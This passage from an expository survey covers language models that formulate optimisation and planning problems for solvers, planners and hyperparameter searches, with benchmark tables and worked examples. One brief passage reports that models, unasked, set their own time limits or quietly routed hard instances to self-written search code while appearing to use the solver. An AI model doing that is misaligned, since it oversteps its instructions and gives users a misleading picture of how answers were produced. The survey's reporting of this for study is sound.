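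- **Plain Python.** The model writes the whole search algorithm itself and may not call a solver. This is tool-making.
- **Python with OR-Tools.** The model states the variables, constraints and objective in Python, and CP-SAT, a solver in Google's OR-Tools library, does the search.
- **MiniZinc with OR-Tools.** The model writes the formulation in MiniZinc, a language made for this purpose, and CP-SAT again does the search.

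The model could revise its program up to four times if the program failed on a small instance or took too long on a harder one, but neither trial checked whether the answer was correct. Each finished program then had 256 seconds per instance, and a separate program compared its answers with a reference. The table gives the share of all instances answered correctly and, in brackets, the share of returned answers that were correct.

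| Language model | Plain Python | Python with OR-Tools | MiniZinc with OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% (60.9%) | 43.9% (83.9%) | 30.0% (88.8%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% (81.2%) | 70.2% (89.3%) | 52.2% (92.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% (85.6%) | 71.6% (87.8%) | 54.4% (92.5%) |

Python with OR-Tools gave the most correct answers for all three models. It beat plain Python by 15 points for DeepSeek, 7 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 for Gemini. Plain Python also returned feasible but suboptimal answers, which almost never happened with CP-SAT.

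Programs written in MiniZinc produced fewer correct answers than programs written in Python with OR-Tools, although both used the same solver. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models are less fluent in MiniZinc. But MiniZinc rejects badly formed programs before the search begins, so the answers it returned were the most reliable. Someone who would rather have no schedule than a wrong one might therefore choose MiniZinc. Most of the missing answers in the experiment were timeouts, which can happen even with a correct formulation if it is hard for the solver.

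DeepSeek scored 43.9% on Wang and colleagues' problems, far above its 0.5% on the retail problems. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that Wang and colleagues took their problems from public libraries, where many have well-known formulations. Familiarity can also mislead a model. In one problem, a buyer only has to visit enough markets to fill a shopping list, but a model required a route through all of them, as in the travelling-salesman problem.

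Wang and colleagues traced such errors by hand for the twelve problems with the most wrong answers from Python with OR-Tools. These problems accounted for 750 of the 837 answers that violated the reference formulation, and every error came from translating the words into code. In 38% of cases, the model had dropped one or two constraints from a long description. In another 36%, the model's interpretation of the output format differed from the one used in the checking program, so part of the measured error rate reflects unclear instructions. The model mistook the problem for a familiar one in 16% of cases and misread special values, such as a zero that stood for something else, in the remaining 10%.

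### Asking for a faster program

Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked for efficiency and suggested standard techniques, such as tighter bounds. A correct bound can help a solver discard cases sooner, but a wrong one removes the optimum without warning. In the original packing problem, a model might add the line a = 1 because A has the best value per unit of weight. The solver would then finish sooner and certify 30 as the optimum, although B and C together are worth 48.

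The median gain in speed was only 3–12%. With plain Python and Python with OR-Tools, 40–63% of the instances solved under both prompts took longer under the new prompt. Correctness rose or fell by less than four percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini. DeepSeek's correctness with OR-Tools fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and the share of its returned answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

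The harm depended on whether the models could justify what they added. Among the programs with unproven bounds, correctness rose by 2.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose bounds were usually valid, and fell by 6.7 points for DeepSeek. Stronger models may be able to speed up a solver safely. But on two MiniZinc problems, GPT-5.3-Codex replaced the optimisation with a search for any solution that reached a value it had not proved optimal, and correctness fell by an average of 33 points. Wang and colleagues recommend that the model state the problem, leave the search to the solver, and have any shortcuts checked separately.

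Models may also take over the search from the solver without being asked. Wang and colleagues had to forbid models from setting a time limit inside the program and from sending hard instances to Python search code they had written themselves when the solver failed. A program with such a fallback would still appear to delegate to the solver, but the model's own code would do the optimising on the hardest instances.

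### What solver messages can repair

The standard remedy for a failed run is to send the solver's error message back to the language model. Peran and colleagues attribute 21–31% of failures to pure coding errors, and this remedy does little for the rest. *OptimAI* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which over 99% of the generated programs ran without error. It correctly solved 82.3% of the 605 problems in the Optibench benchmark, so at least one program in six ran but gave a wrong answer.

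Solver messages are more informative when no solution exists. The solver can then return an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together but could be if any one were removed. *ORLoopBench* (2026) tests whether language models can use such reports to repair a formulation. Suppose the customer wants both A and B in the bag. Together they weigh 11, so the conflicting constraints are "take A", "take B" and the weight limit of 10. Deleting any one of the three makes the problem solvable, but only the customer can decide which one can be dropped. If the model deletes the weight limit, the solver will return an overweight bag without reporting an error.

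Asking the model to review its own work has a similar weakness. Peran and colleagues report that models alternate between correct and incorrect formulations, or change code that was already right.

### Changing the numbers to find missing rules

ReLoop instead tests how the formulation behaves by changing a number in a constraint and checking whether the optimal value changes. If the bag's capacity drops from 10 to 5, the optimum of the original problem should fall from 48 to 24. If it stays at 48, the weight limit is probably missing. These tests, together with the repairs they prompted, raised Claude Opus's share of correct formulations on the retail problems from 22.6% (43) to 31.1% (59), which still left more than two-thirds wrong.

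The packing problem shows how such a test can miss an error. A formulation without the rule about B and C also falls from 48 to 24, so it passes, and the rule contains no number to change. Someone could force both items into the bag and check that the solver rejects the result, but a model that overlooked the rule when writing the formulation may overlook it again when writing the test. A formulation with a capacity of 11 instead of 10 would also respond to changes and pass. The test can also raise a false alarm. If the bag held 20 units, all three items would fit with room to spare, so lowering the limit to 19 would change nothing even if the formulation included the constraint.

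The tester also has to know which number in the program is the capacity. ReLoop asks a language model to identify it, and the model can make a mistake. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) moves this step to the beginning, where a language model lists every number in the description with its role and a program checks that each listed value occurs in the text. This would catch a capacity of 11 if 11 didn't appear in the text, but it wouldn't catch two numbers from the text with their roles swapped.

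Tests can also draw on knowledge of the application. *OptiLoop* (2026) checks supply plans for signs of error, such as a plan of all zeros when there are orders to fill, or quantities that change in the wrong direction when a price changes. These checks don't need a known correct answer, but someone who knows the business has to write them.

*ORSMT* (2026), published in October, compares the written mathematics with the code using a tool that can prove whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution. It found 1,905 outputs in which the two did not match. In some, the code allowed decisions that the mathematics ruled out. ReLoop returned a result for 1,109 of those and passed 1,090. These are not necessarily all ReLoop's mistakes, since the code may have been right and the written mathematics wrong. A formal comparison can also miss errors, because if the rule about B and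 C is missing from both versions, they still match.

### Trying several formulations

A language model can also write several formulations, with a search algorithm choosing which options to develop. Xiao and colleagues describe Autoformulation, which builds a tree that branches first over the parameters and variables, then over the objective, and finally over the equality and inequality constraints. An evaluator scores the complete formulations, and the search spends more time on the branches that led to good scores.

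OptimAI does something similar with plans for solving the problem. The model writes several plans and a program for each, and a formula decides which program to debug next. The formula adds a bonus to the model's score for a plan, and the bonus is larger the less often the system has worked on that plan:

UCBᵢ = rᵢ + c√(ln N / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the score of plan i, nᵢ is the number of times the system has worked on it, N is the total over all plans, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, a plan with a score of 0.7 after four rounds gets 0.7 + 0.63 = 1.33, and one with a score of 0.5 after one round gets 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77. The system therefore switches to the second plan. Switching is useful because the plan that eventually worked was the system's first choice only about 40% of the time.

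But the loop ends when a program works, and a program with a missing rule can appear to work. Both kinds of search depend on the evaluator. If it cannot detect that b + c ≤ 1 is missing, more candidates will not help, and ranking them by optimal value would favour the formulation without the rule, because its optimal value is higher.

### Training on the solver's result

*Solver-Informed RL* (2025), or SIRL, uses the solver to train the language model. Each training example is a problem description with its known optimal value. The model writes a formulation and code, the solver runs the code, and the result sets the reward for reinforcement learning. *PEARL* (2026) describes SIRL's reward as a score for whether the finished program runs, is feasible and reaches the right value. Peran and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter version beat DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3 on most benchmarks.

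SIRL's model learns to write formulations rather than solutions, so a solver still does the search each time. The reward depends mainly on whether the solver's final value matches the answer key. With a bag of 9 units, a formulation that omits the rule about B and C still reaches the correct value of 30 and earns full credit. If the answer key were wrong, a formulation with a matching error would also earn the reward.

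Later methods change when and how the model gets its reward. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) gives credit for the answer only if the code runs and the result agrees with the label, which need not be a number. PEARL lets the model use the solver while it is still building the formulation, so the model can respond to a failed run before finishing. One improvement that would take little extra work is to run each training formulation on several sets of data, as Wang and colleagues did in their tests, since testing with a bag of 10 units would reveal the rule that went unnoticed with a bag of 9.

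### Asking the user

All these remedies treat the description as complete, but people often find out what they want only when they see a proposal. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) studied this with a simplified version of a real problem, in which San Francisco's school district wanted new start times. Each of ten schools must start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules.

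Language models played the users, who were parents, principals and officials. Each had a hidden scoring rule that combined a preferred time for one school, a limit on how many pupils start at once (which affects the number of buses) and a limit on the average change from current times. The users did not reveal the rule. For example, a parent might say that early drop-offs were hard for the family, and mention crowding only after seeing a schedule in which too many schools started together. The researchers created 436 users and ran most of the experiments with GPT-4.1 on both sides.

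After a single exchange, 16.7% of simulated users had a schedule with the highest possible score. The share rose to 26.3% when the researchers told them to share everything at the start, and to 65.1% after a conversation of up to 20 turns. Part of this gain probably comes from having more attempts, since the researchers judged each conversation by its best schedule. The simulated users also had a tool for checking whether a schedule was the best possible for them. Real people have no such tool, so the experiment is better evidence that conversation helps than of how much it helps.

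The comparison between four designs of the optimisation agent is fairer, because they all spoke to the same users under the same rules:

| Design | Users who reached their best schedule | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| Code, with a description of the problem and a basic formulation | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| The same, with the solver's output as a readable schedule | 54.8% | 6.1 |
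| Four fixed tools instead of code | 65.1% | 6.5 |

The general chatbot often did not formulate an optimisation problem. It tried schedules one by one, so the language model was again acting as the optimiser. This worked tolerably with ten schools but would not with hundreds. The second design used a solver but sometimes misread the raw output and presented a schedule that the solver had never returned. Such a misreading can give the user a wrong schedule even when the formulation is correct and the solution is certified.

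The third design still allowed silent failures. In one conversation with a simulated principal, the agent offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time. It then wrote code that let one school have no start time, which broke the most basic rule of the problem. The principal saw only the conversation and had no way to notice.

The fixed tools made this impossible. The agent could require or forbid a start time for a school, change the weight of an objective, set a limit on an objective, or remove a constraint it had added. When the same principal asked for a late start and little disruption, the solver found no schedule that met both limits. The agent explained the conflict and offered alternatives. However, the agent can only handle requests that the designers foresaw. The designers also knew in advance what the simulated users cared about, which probably favoured the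 tools.

With GPT-5, the general chatbot's success rate rose to 44.7%, while the design with fixed tools stayed about level at 63.3%. Drossman and colleagues developed the tools and instructions for GPT-4.1 and suspect they would need adjusting for GPT-5. Without instructions to use a solver, GPT-5 still searched by trial and error, but more systematically.

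## Planning with and without a classical planner

The solution to a planning problem is a sequence of actions, and each action changes which actions are possible next. This differs from a packing problem or a production plan, where the solution is a set of values. A delivery robot, a lift and a satellite with a list of photographs to take all need such sequences. Classical planning is the simplest version, with one agent, complete knowledge of the situation and actions whose results are certain.

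### Three blocks and a robot arm

*Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses three blocks on a table to show how goals can conflict. C is on top of A, and B is by itself. A robot arm that can hold one block at a time has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. If it starts with the goal it can reach at once and puts B on C, A ends up under both of them, and the arm has to take the pile apart.

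A state is the set of facts true at one moment, such as "C is on A" or "the arm is empty". An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it, and effects, the facts that it adds and deletes. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold just before that action and all the goal facts hold at the end.

Most planners read problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file contains the rules and works for any number of blocks. One of its four actions takes a block off another:

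```
(:action unstack
  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
                     (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x))
                     (not (arm-empty))))
```

Here ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks, and "clear" means that nothing is on top. A problem file describes one particular task:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (arm-empty) (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
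       (clear b) (clear c))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The shortest plan has six actions: take C off A, put it on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B.

### How a planner searches

Trying every sequence of actions quickly becomes impractical, because three blocks can form 13 arrangements and ten can form almost 59 million. Most planners therefore use heuristic search. A heuristic is an estimate of how many actions separate a state from the goal, and the planner explores states with low estimates first.

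The widely used FF heuristic estimates the number of actions left as if actions never deleted facts. For the starting state it gives five actions instead of six, because an arm that has picked up C still counts as empty and never needs to put C down. The estimate falls to four whether the arm begins by putting B on C or by putting C on the table, although the goal is actually eight actions away in the first case and four in the second. With C on the table, picking up B next lowers the estimate to three, while with B on C, the only possible action is to take B off again, which leaves the estimate at four. The planner therefore continues from the state with C on the table.

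Planners also look for landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. "A is clear" is a landmark here, because the arm can't lift A while C is on it.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, can look for any valid plan or for an optimal one, meaning a plan with the fewest actions or the lowest total action cost. To prove a plan optimal, it has to rule out every better plan, which can take much longer.

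### The model as translator

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a classical planner the way OptiMUS uses a solver. The user describes a task in words, and GPT-4 translates the description into a PDDL problem file. The planner, Fast Downward, then searches for a plan, and GPT-4 translates the plan back into words. A human expert writes the domain file beforehand, so GPT-4 only has to specify the objects, the initial state and the goal. The prompt includes one example description with its problem file.

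The test covered seven domains with 20 tasks each, including a robot bartender and a robot that changes tyres. On its own, GPT-4 found valid plans for 24 of the 140 tasks, and 13 of them were optimal. With the planner, the system found valid plans for at least 97 tasks, and 64 of them were optimal. Nearly all of the other 33 came from the bartender and tyre domains, where the search for an optimal plan often reached its 200-second limit and a quicker search for any valid plan succeeded.

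Liu and colleagues also asked a home robot to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away a soup can from the side table. GPT-4's own plan delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can, at a total cost of 31. The planner searched over costs and found a plan with a total cost of 22, in which the robot carried the bottle with it and put it down to deal with the can on the way.

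Most failures came from the translation. Without the worked example, the system solved no tasks. On one five-block problem, GPT-4 invented a fact called "empty" and omitted the fact that one block was on the table. In the floor-painting domain, it left out connections between tiles, which made the goal unreachable, and the system solved none of the 20 tasks. Such an omission at least stops the planner from returning a plan. If the goal is wrong, the planner can still return a valid plan for it, so the error can go unnoticed as a silent formulation failure.

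### The claim that language models cannot plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) objected to using language models only as "glorified translators". But it also argued that a language model can neither plan by itself nor check its own plans.

Kambhampati and colleagues' main evidence was a test in which they gave the actions and objects in block-stacking problems misleading names. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems described in words with the original names, but only one with the misleading names. Claude 3 Opus fell from 356 to none. Renaming makes no difference to a planner, which uses only the relations between the symbols. The researchers concluded that the models were probably recalling plans similar to those in their training data.

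They also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model can't be reasoning its way to every answer. Some questions need far more computation than others, but a model takes a constant time to produce each token (a small unit of text), however hard the question is.

The evidence on checking came from graph colouring, a problem in which linked points must have different colours. GPT-4 did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when it made a single attempt, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

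LLM-Modulo lets a language model propose complete plans and has outside critics accept or reject them. "Hard" critics check correctness, and "soft" critics, which may be language models, judge qualities such as style. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the user receives it. Otherwise, a program combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

For classical problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that checks plans against the PDDL files. Suppose block C starts on A, and the model proposes to pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. VAL updates the state after each action and stops at the third, because A is not clear. The next prompt can include this error, and the model may then move C off A first.

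The language model is still the optimiser, since it chooses every candidate. The checker makes the system sound, because it rejects every invalid plan, but not complete, because the model may never propose a valid one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate reached 82% for block stacking and 70% for a delivery domain, but only about 10% for blocks with misleading names. Some of the gain probably came from having more attempts, since VAL accepts any valid plan the model proposes.

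Kambhampati and colleagues argue for this design over LLM+P because a planner needs the entire problem in a language it can parse, while each critic needs only the part it checks. They applied the loop to a travel-planning benchmark with budgets and common-sense requirements, such as a variety of attractions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate rose about sixfold, but from a previous best of only 0.7%. They concede that a planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle.

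Later in 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, still described progress on PlanBench since GPT-3 as surprisingly slow.

### GPT-5 draws level with LAMA

Results from the next generation of models undermined the general claim. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave three models and LAMA the same tasks. LAMA is a planner that runs within Fast Downward and finds valid plans quickly.

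All figures below come from this first version of the study. A later version, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, uses the planner Scorpion Maidu as its baseline and adds newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks to stack or 470 lift passengers to deliver. Each prompt contained the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. LAMA had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory.

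The researchers then replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string and repeated the test. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45, first with the standard names and then with random ones. LAMA's results are the same for both.

| Domain | LAMA | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 19 / 3 | 21 / 28 | 21 / 12 |
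| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 33 / 28 | 38 / 25 | 38 / 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 5 / 0 | 6 / 5 | 10 / 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 27 / 14 | 23 / 9 | 35 / 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 9 / 5 | 6 / 8 | 14 / 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 15 / 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 15 | 38 / 34 | 30 / 39 | 45 / 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 16 / 9 | 22 / 27 | 27 / 21 |
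| All 360 tasks | 204 | 157 / 93 | 155 / 146 | 205 / 152 |

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks with standard names, one more than LAMA. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 500 actions, and a single wrong action would have made such a plan invalid. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models cannot produce executable plans.

Random names reduced GPT-5's total by 26% and DeepSeek R1's by 41%, so the original names helped. But GPT-5 still solved 152 tasks with meaningless names, which recall of familiar plans can't easily explain. Gemini's total fell by only 6%, but it solved 14 fewer lift tasks and seven more block tasks, where it equalled LAMA.

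Gemini also wrote much more reasoning text when the names were random. This weakens the argument from constant time per token, because a model can do more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens before it answers.

### What the draw depends on

GPT-5 and LAMA solved nearly the same number of tasks overall but had very different strengths. In Childsnack and Spanner together, GPT-5 solved 83 tasks and LAMA solved 33. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 of 270 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. LAMA was ahead in five of those six domains and tied with GPT-5 in the other.

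Spanner shows why a planner can do badly on a task that looks easy. The agent walks along a path, collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. Each spanner works only once, and the agent cannot go back for more. Picking up every spanner on the way solves all the tasks. But an estimate that ignores deletions treats a single spanner as enough for every nut, so it does not guide the planner to collect the rest. This probably explains much of LAMA's low score on Spanner, where GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks.

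VAL can check a plan from any source, so a user could run both systems and keep whichever plan is valid. GPT-5 solved three floor-painting tasks that LAMA could not. Even if GPT-5 added nothing in the domains where LAMA solved more tasks, the two together would have solved at least 257 of the 360 tasks, about 50 more than either alone.

The comparison also depends on the choice of problems. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine slightly older models on 93 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode, each solved 63.4%. Fast Downward, in a LAMA configuration with a ten-minute limit, failed on only two problems. In the newer study, LAMA failed on 156 of 360. GPT-5 therefore reached parity on tasks that were also hard for the planner, whereas the older problems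 were much easier for it.

Goebel and Zips also measured execution fidelity, the share of a plan's actions that can be carried out. It was 73.4% for o1 and 13.9% for Llama 405B. A robot that executed these plans unchecked could stop halfway through a job. Because the problems had been public for years, Goebel and Zips could not tell whether the models' successes in the block and lift domains came from reasoning or memory. The newly generated tasks with random names are better evidence on that question.

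### Following actions and surveying every state

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some parts of planning improve more slowly than others. It uses a benchmark that divides planning into eight kinds of question, with 130 questions of each kind. Some kinds concern single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action leads to. Others concern all the states that could follow, such as which facts can ever become true or which are landmarks.

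Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. Two abilities explained the results best. *Operational reasoning* is the ability to work out single steps, and *structural enumeration* is the ability to reason about what is reachable across the whole set of states. The probability of a correct answer is a product:

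p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ converts each difference into a probability. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the model answers correctly 18% of the time. Perfecting the first ability would raise this to only 20%.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but had little effect on structural enumeration. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, correctly answered 56.9% of questions about which facts are reachable. Its accuracy rose to 70.0% when it was given a complete and correct enumeration, and fell to 35.4% when it had to write a program to produce the enumeration itself, mostly because the program described the wrong problem or searched it incorrectly. Whenever the program's enumeration was correct, the final answer was too, so the weak point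 was again translating the problem into a form that a program could search.

These results do not contradict GPT-5's performance. Huang and colleagues tested open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger proprietary models may not have the same weakness. The tasks also differ, because one valid plan is enough to show that a goal is reachable, while showing that a fact is unreachable requires accounting for every route to it, which a long chain of correct single steps does not do.

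### What a planner still adds

The same difference explains why completeness is still an argument for delegating to a planner. A planner that searches the whole state space without finding a plan has proved that none exists, whereas a language model's statement that a task is impossible is not a proof. In Goebel and Zips's test, o1 sometimes gave no plan because it had concluded that there was no solution, although Fast Downward solved all but two of the problems. In practice, however, a planner may run out of time before it finishes searching, in which case it has not proved that the task is impossible.

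Optimality also requires a claim about every possible plan. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, so GPT-5's result doesn't show that it can find the shortest one. VAL can confirm that a plan works and add up its cost, but it cannot determine whether a lower-cost plan exists. A warehouse that repeats the same route a thousand times a day would have good reason to search for an optimal plan, while any valid plan may be enough for a single errand.

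Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in efficiency between LAMA and the language models at several orders of magnitude. The experiments cost about US$100 for GPT-5 and US$9 for DeepSeek R1. If those sums cover both sets of tasks, each valid plan cost about 28 cents with GPT-5 and 4 cents with DeepSeek R1. LAMA needed one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

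Delegating to a planner adds expense when a language model has to write and repair the PDDL. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) notes that systems descended from LLM+P often call a frontier model at every repair step, so the cost rises with the number of repairs. It instead trains a small local model to choose the next step. Once a domain file is correct, however, the planner can use it for any number of tasks.

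A language model can also help a planner without taking over the search. Yu and colleagues first split a large problem into smaller ones. When the planner Fast Downward runs out of time on one of these, a language model suggests an intermediate state for the planner to aim for. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write the heuristic as Python code. A bad suggestion can waste time or send the search into a dead end, but the planner still applies only actions whose preconditions hold.

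Both arrangements need an outside check. A planner is sound by design, but a bug in it or an error in translating its plan back into words can still produce a wrong answer. The check is essential for a plan that a language model wrote itself. VAL can check a plan with little compute because it follows one sequence of actions and does not search.

But VAL needs a PDDL description, and in the comparison with LAMA the language models were given one. GPT-5 therefore matched the planner only at searching for a plan, and the experiment did not address who would write the description. Even if a language model does all the planning, someone still has to formalise a user's request in ordinary words before a program can check the plan. Once that is done, running a planner as well takes little extra work.

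For such systems, the more recent evidence favours delegating the search to a planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares direct planning with a system in which a trained model writes the PDDL, Fast Downward searches for a plan, and the planner's error messages guide repairs. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 42.3%, 64.2% and 6.2% of the tasks in three domains when planning directly, and the system with the planner did better in all three. The two approaches used different language models, and the one that wrote the PDDL had special training, so the planner may not account for all of the improvement.

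## Tuning the training of a small language model

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before a neural network is trained, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. A planner can search because someone has written down what every action does, but no such description exists for training a neural network, so finding good hyperparameters is a black-box optimisation problem. A language model might have an advantage over a conventional optimiser here, because its training text contains a great deal about neural networks and the conventional optimiser starts with none of that knowledge.

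### Five minutes per experiment

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gave this job to a coding agent. His repository has three important files. One holds the data preparation and the evaluation code, which the agent must not touch. The second is the training script for a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a human edits. The agent then works in a loop:

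1. It edits the training script.
2. The script trains the model for five minutes on a single GPU.
3. The evaluation code measures the model's validation bits per byte.
4. If the score has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it.

This gives about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

Bits per byte measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the text has B bytes and the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token, the score is −(1/B) Σ log₂ pᵢ. A model that gave every byte a probability of one half would score 1, and better predictions lower the score. Because the score is measured per byte, it does not depend on how a model divides text into tokens.

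A larger model may learn more from each training step, but it completes fewer steps within the five-minute limit. The best settings therefore depend on the speed of the GPU, and Karpathy warns that results from different hardware are not comparable.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of Claude Sonnet agents that lowered the score from 0.99476 to 0.97769. More than half of the improvement came from halving the amount of text per training step, which allowed about twice as many steps. The agents also removed one of the eight layers, which made room for 14% more steps. Both changes were to ordinary hyperparameters. But the agents also cut a matrix calculation inside the training algorithm from five rounds to four, which someone tuning only the usual settings would not have tried.

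In this loop the language model picks every candidate, so it is the optimiser. The objective is fixed and a program measures it, which leaves little room for the formulation errors seen with solvers and planners. It remains unclear whether a language model is good at picking the next experiment.

### Nine ways to pick the next experiment

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on Karpathy's task. To get a search space for the conventional methods, the researchers used a program to go through the training script and collect every constant with a name in capitals and a literal value. It found 14 hyperparameters, including the depth of the model, two batch sizes, four learning rates and a pattern that determines how far back each layer can look in the text. The researchers set the ranges by hand, such as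 4 to 24 layers for depth.

Every method began with Karpathy's settings, which scored about 0.991. Each had 24 hours of training time on an H200 GPU, not counting the time the language models took to produce their suggestions. The researchers ran each method three times with different random seeds. The main language model was Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode switched off.

Four of the methods were conventional: random search, CMA-ES, TPE and SMAC (Bayesian optimisation with a collection of decision trees as the surrogate). Four others relied on a language model. The "fixed-space agent" received the history of trials and suggested values for the 14 hyperparameters, and the "code-editing agent" rewrote the training script as in Karpathy's original. The other two were versions of LLAMBO. The ninth, Centaur, was a hybrid that the researchers designed themselves.

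Some settings made the model too large for the 80 GB of memory available for training, so those runs crashed. The researchers gave them a score of 100, far worse than any real result, so that the optimisers would avoid such settings.

### How CMA-ES works

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is an evolutionary search that describes its population with a bell-shaped probability distribution. The distribution has three parts. The mean m is the current best guess, the step size σ sets how far from it the candidates spread, and the covariance matrix C sets the shape of the spread. Each candidate is x = m + σz, where z is a random vector with covariance C. In its basic form the method repeats these steps:

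1. Draw a group of candidates, often 11 when there are 13 numerical settings.
2. Test them and rank them by score.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Stretch the distribution in the directions that led to good candidates.
5. Increase the step size if recent moves of the mean point the same way, and reduce it if they cancel out.

Suppose the two settings are depth and batch size (the number of text samples processed at once), both on a scale where the current mean is (0, 0). The step size is 1, and C starts as the identity matrix, so the two settings vary independently. Deep models with large batches run out of memory, and the two best candidates are (1, −1) and (2, −1), which are deeper than the current mean but have smaller batches. Weighting them equally gives a new mean of (1.5, −1).

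For step 4, a simplified update mixes the old matrix with the average of yyᵀ over the best candidates, where y = (x − m)/σ is a candidate's displacement from the old mean:

C_new = (1 − c)C + c × average(yyᵀ)

Here the average is [[2.5, −1.5], [−1.5, 1]]. With a learning rate c of 0.2, the new matrix is [[1.3, −0.3], [−0.3, 1]]. Because of the −0.3, deeper candidates will now tend to have smaller batches. The matrix now partly reflects the memory limit, although CMA-ES was given no information about memory. The full method adds a term for the path the mean has taken over several rounds.

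These updates use only the ranking of the candidates. A crashed run with a score of 100 comes last, and a score of 2 would have the same effect.

### How TPE and LLAMBO work

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past trials into good and bad ones, then favours values that are common among the good and rare among the bad. It does not predict a candidate's score. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version that counts the best 35% of trials, rounded up, as good.

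After ten trials, four count as good and six as bad. Suppose a depth of 8 appears in three of the good trials and one of the bad, and a depth of 12 in one of the good and five of the bad. TPE adds 1 to each count so that a value with no trials can still be chosen. The frequencies for a depth of 8 are then 4/6 among the good trials and 2/8 among the bad, a ratio of 2.67. For a depth of 12 they are 2/6 and 6/8, a ratio of 0.44. TPE therefore picks a depth of 8 six times as often as a depth of 12, except in the 15% of choices it makes at random. Crashed runs count as bad trials, so TPE picks the values that cause them less often.

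LLAMBO is Bayesian optimisation with a language model as the surrogate. The prompt lists earlier settings with their results, and the model predicts how a new candidate would perform. Ferreira and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of the method and a version from OptunaHub, a public library. The library version only predicts whether a candidate will be in the top 20%, and it does not show failed trials to the language model.

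### The results

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the best score over three runs, and the share of trials that ran out of memory. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Language model | Best score | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | – | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | – | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
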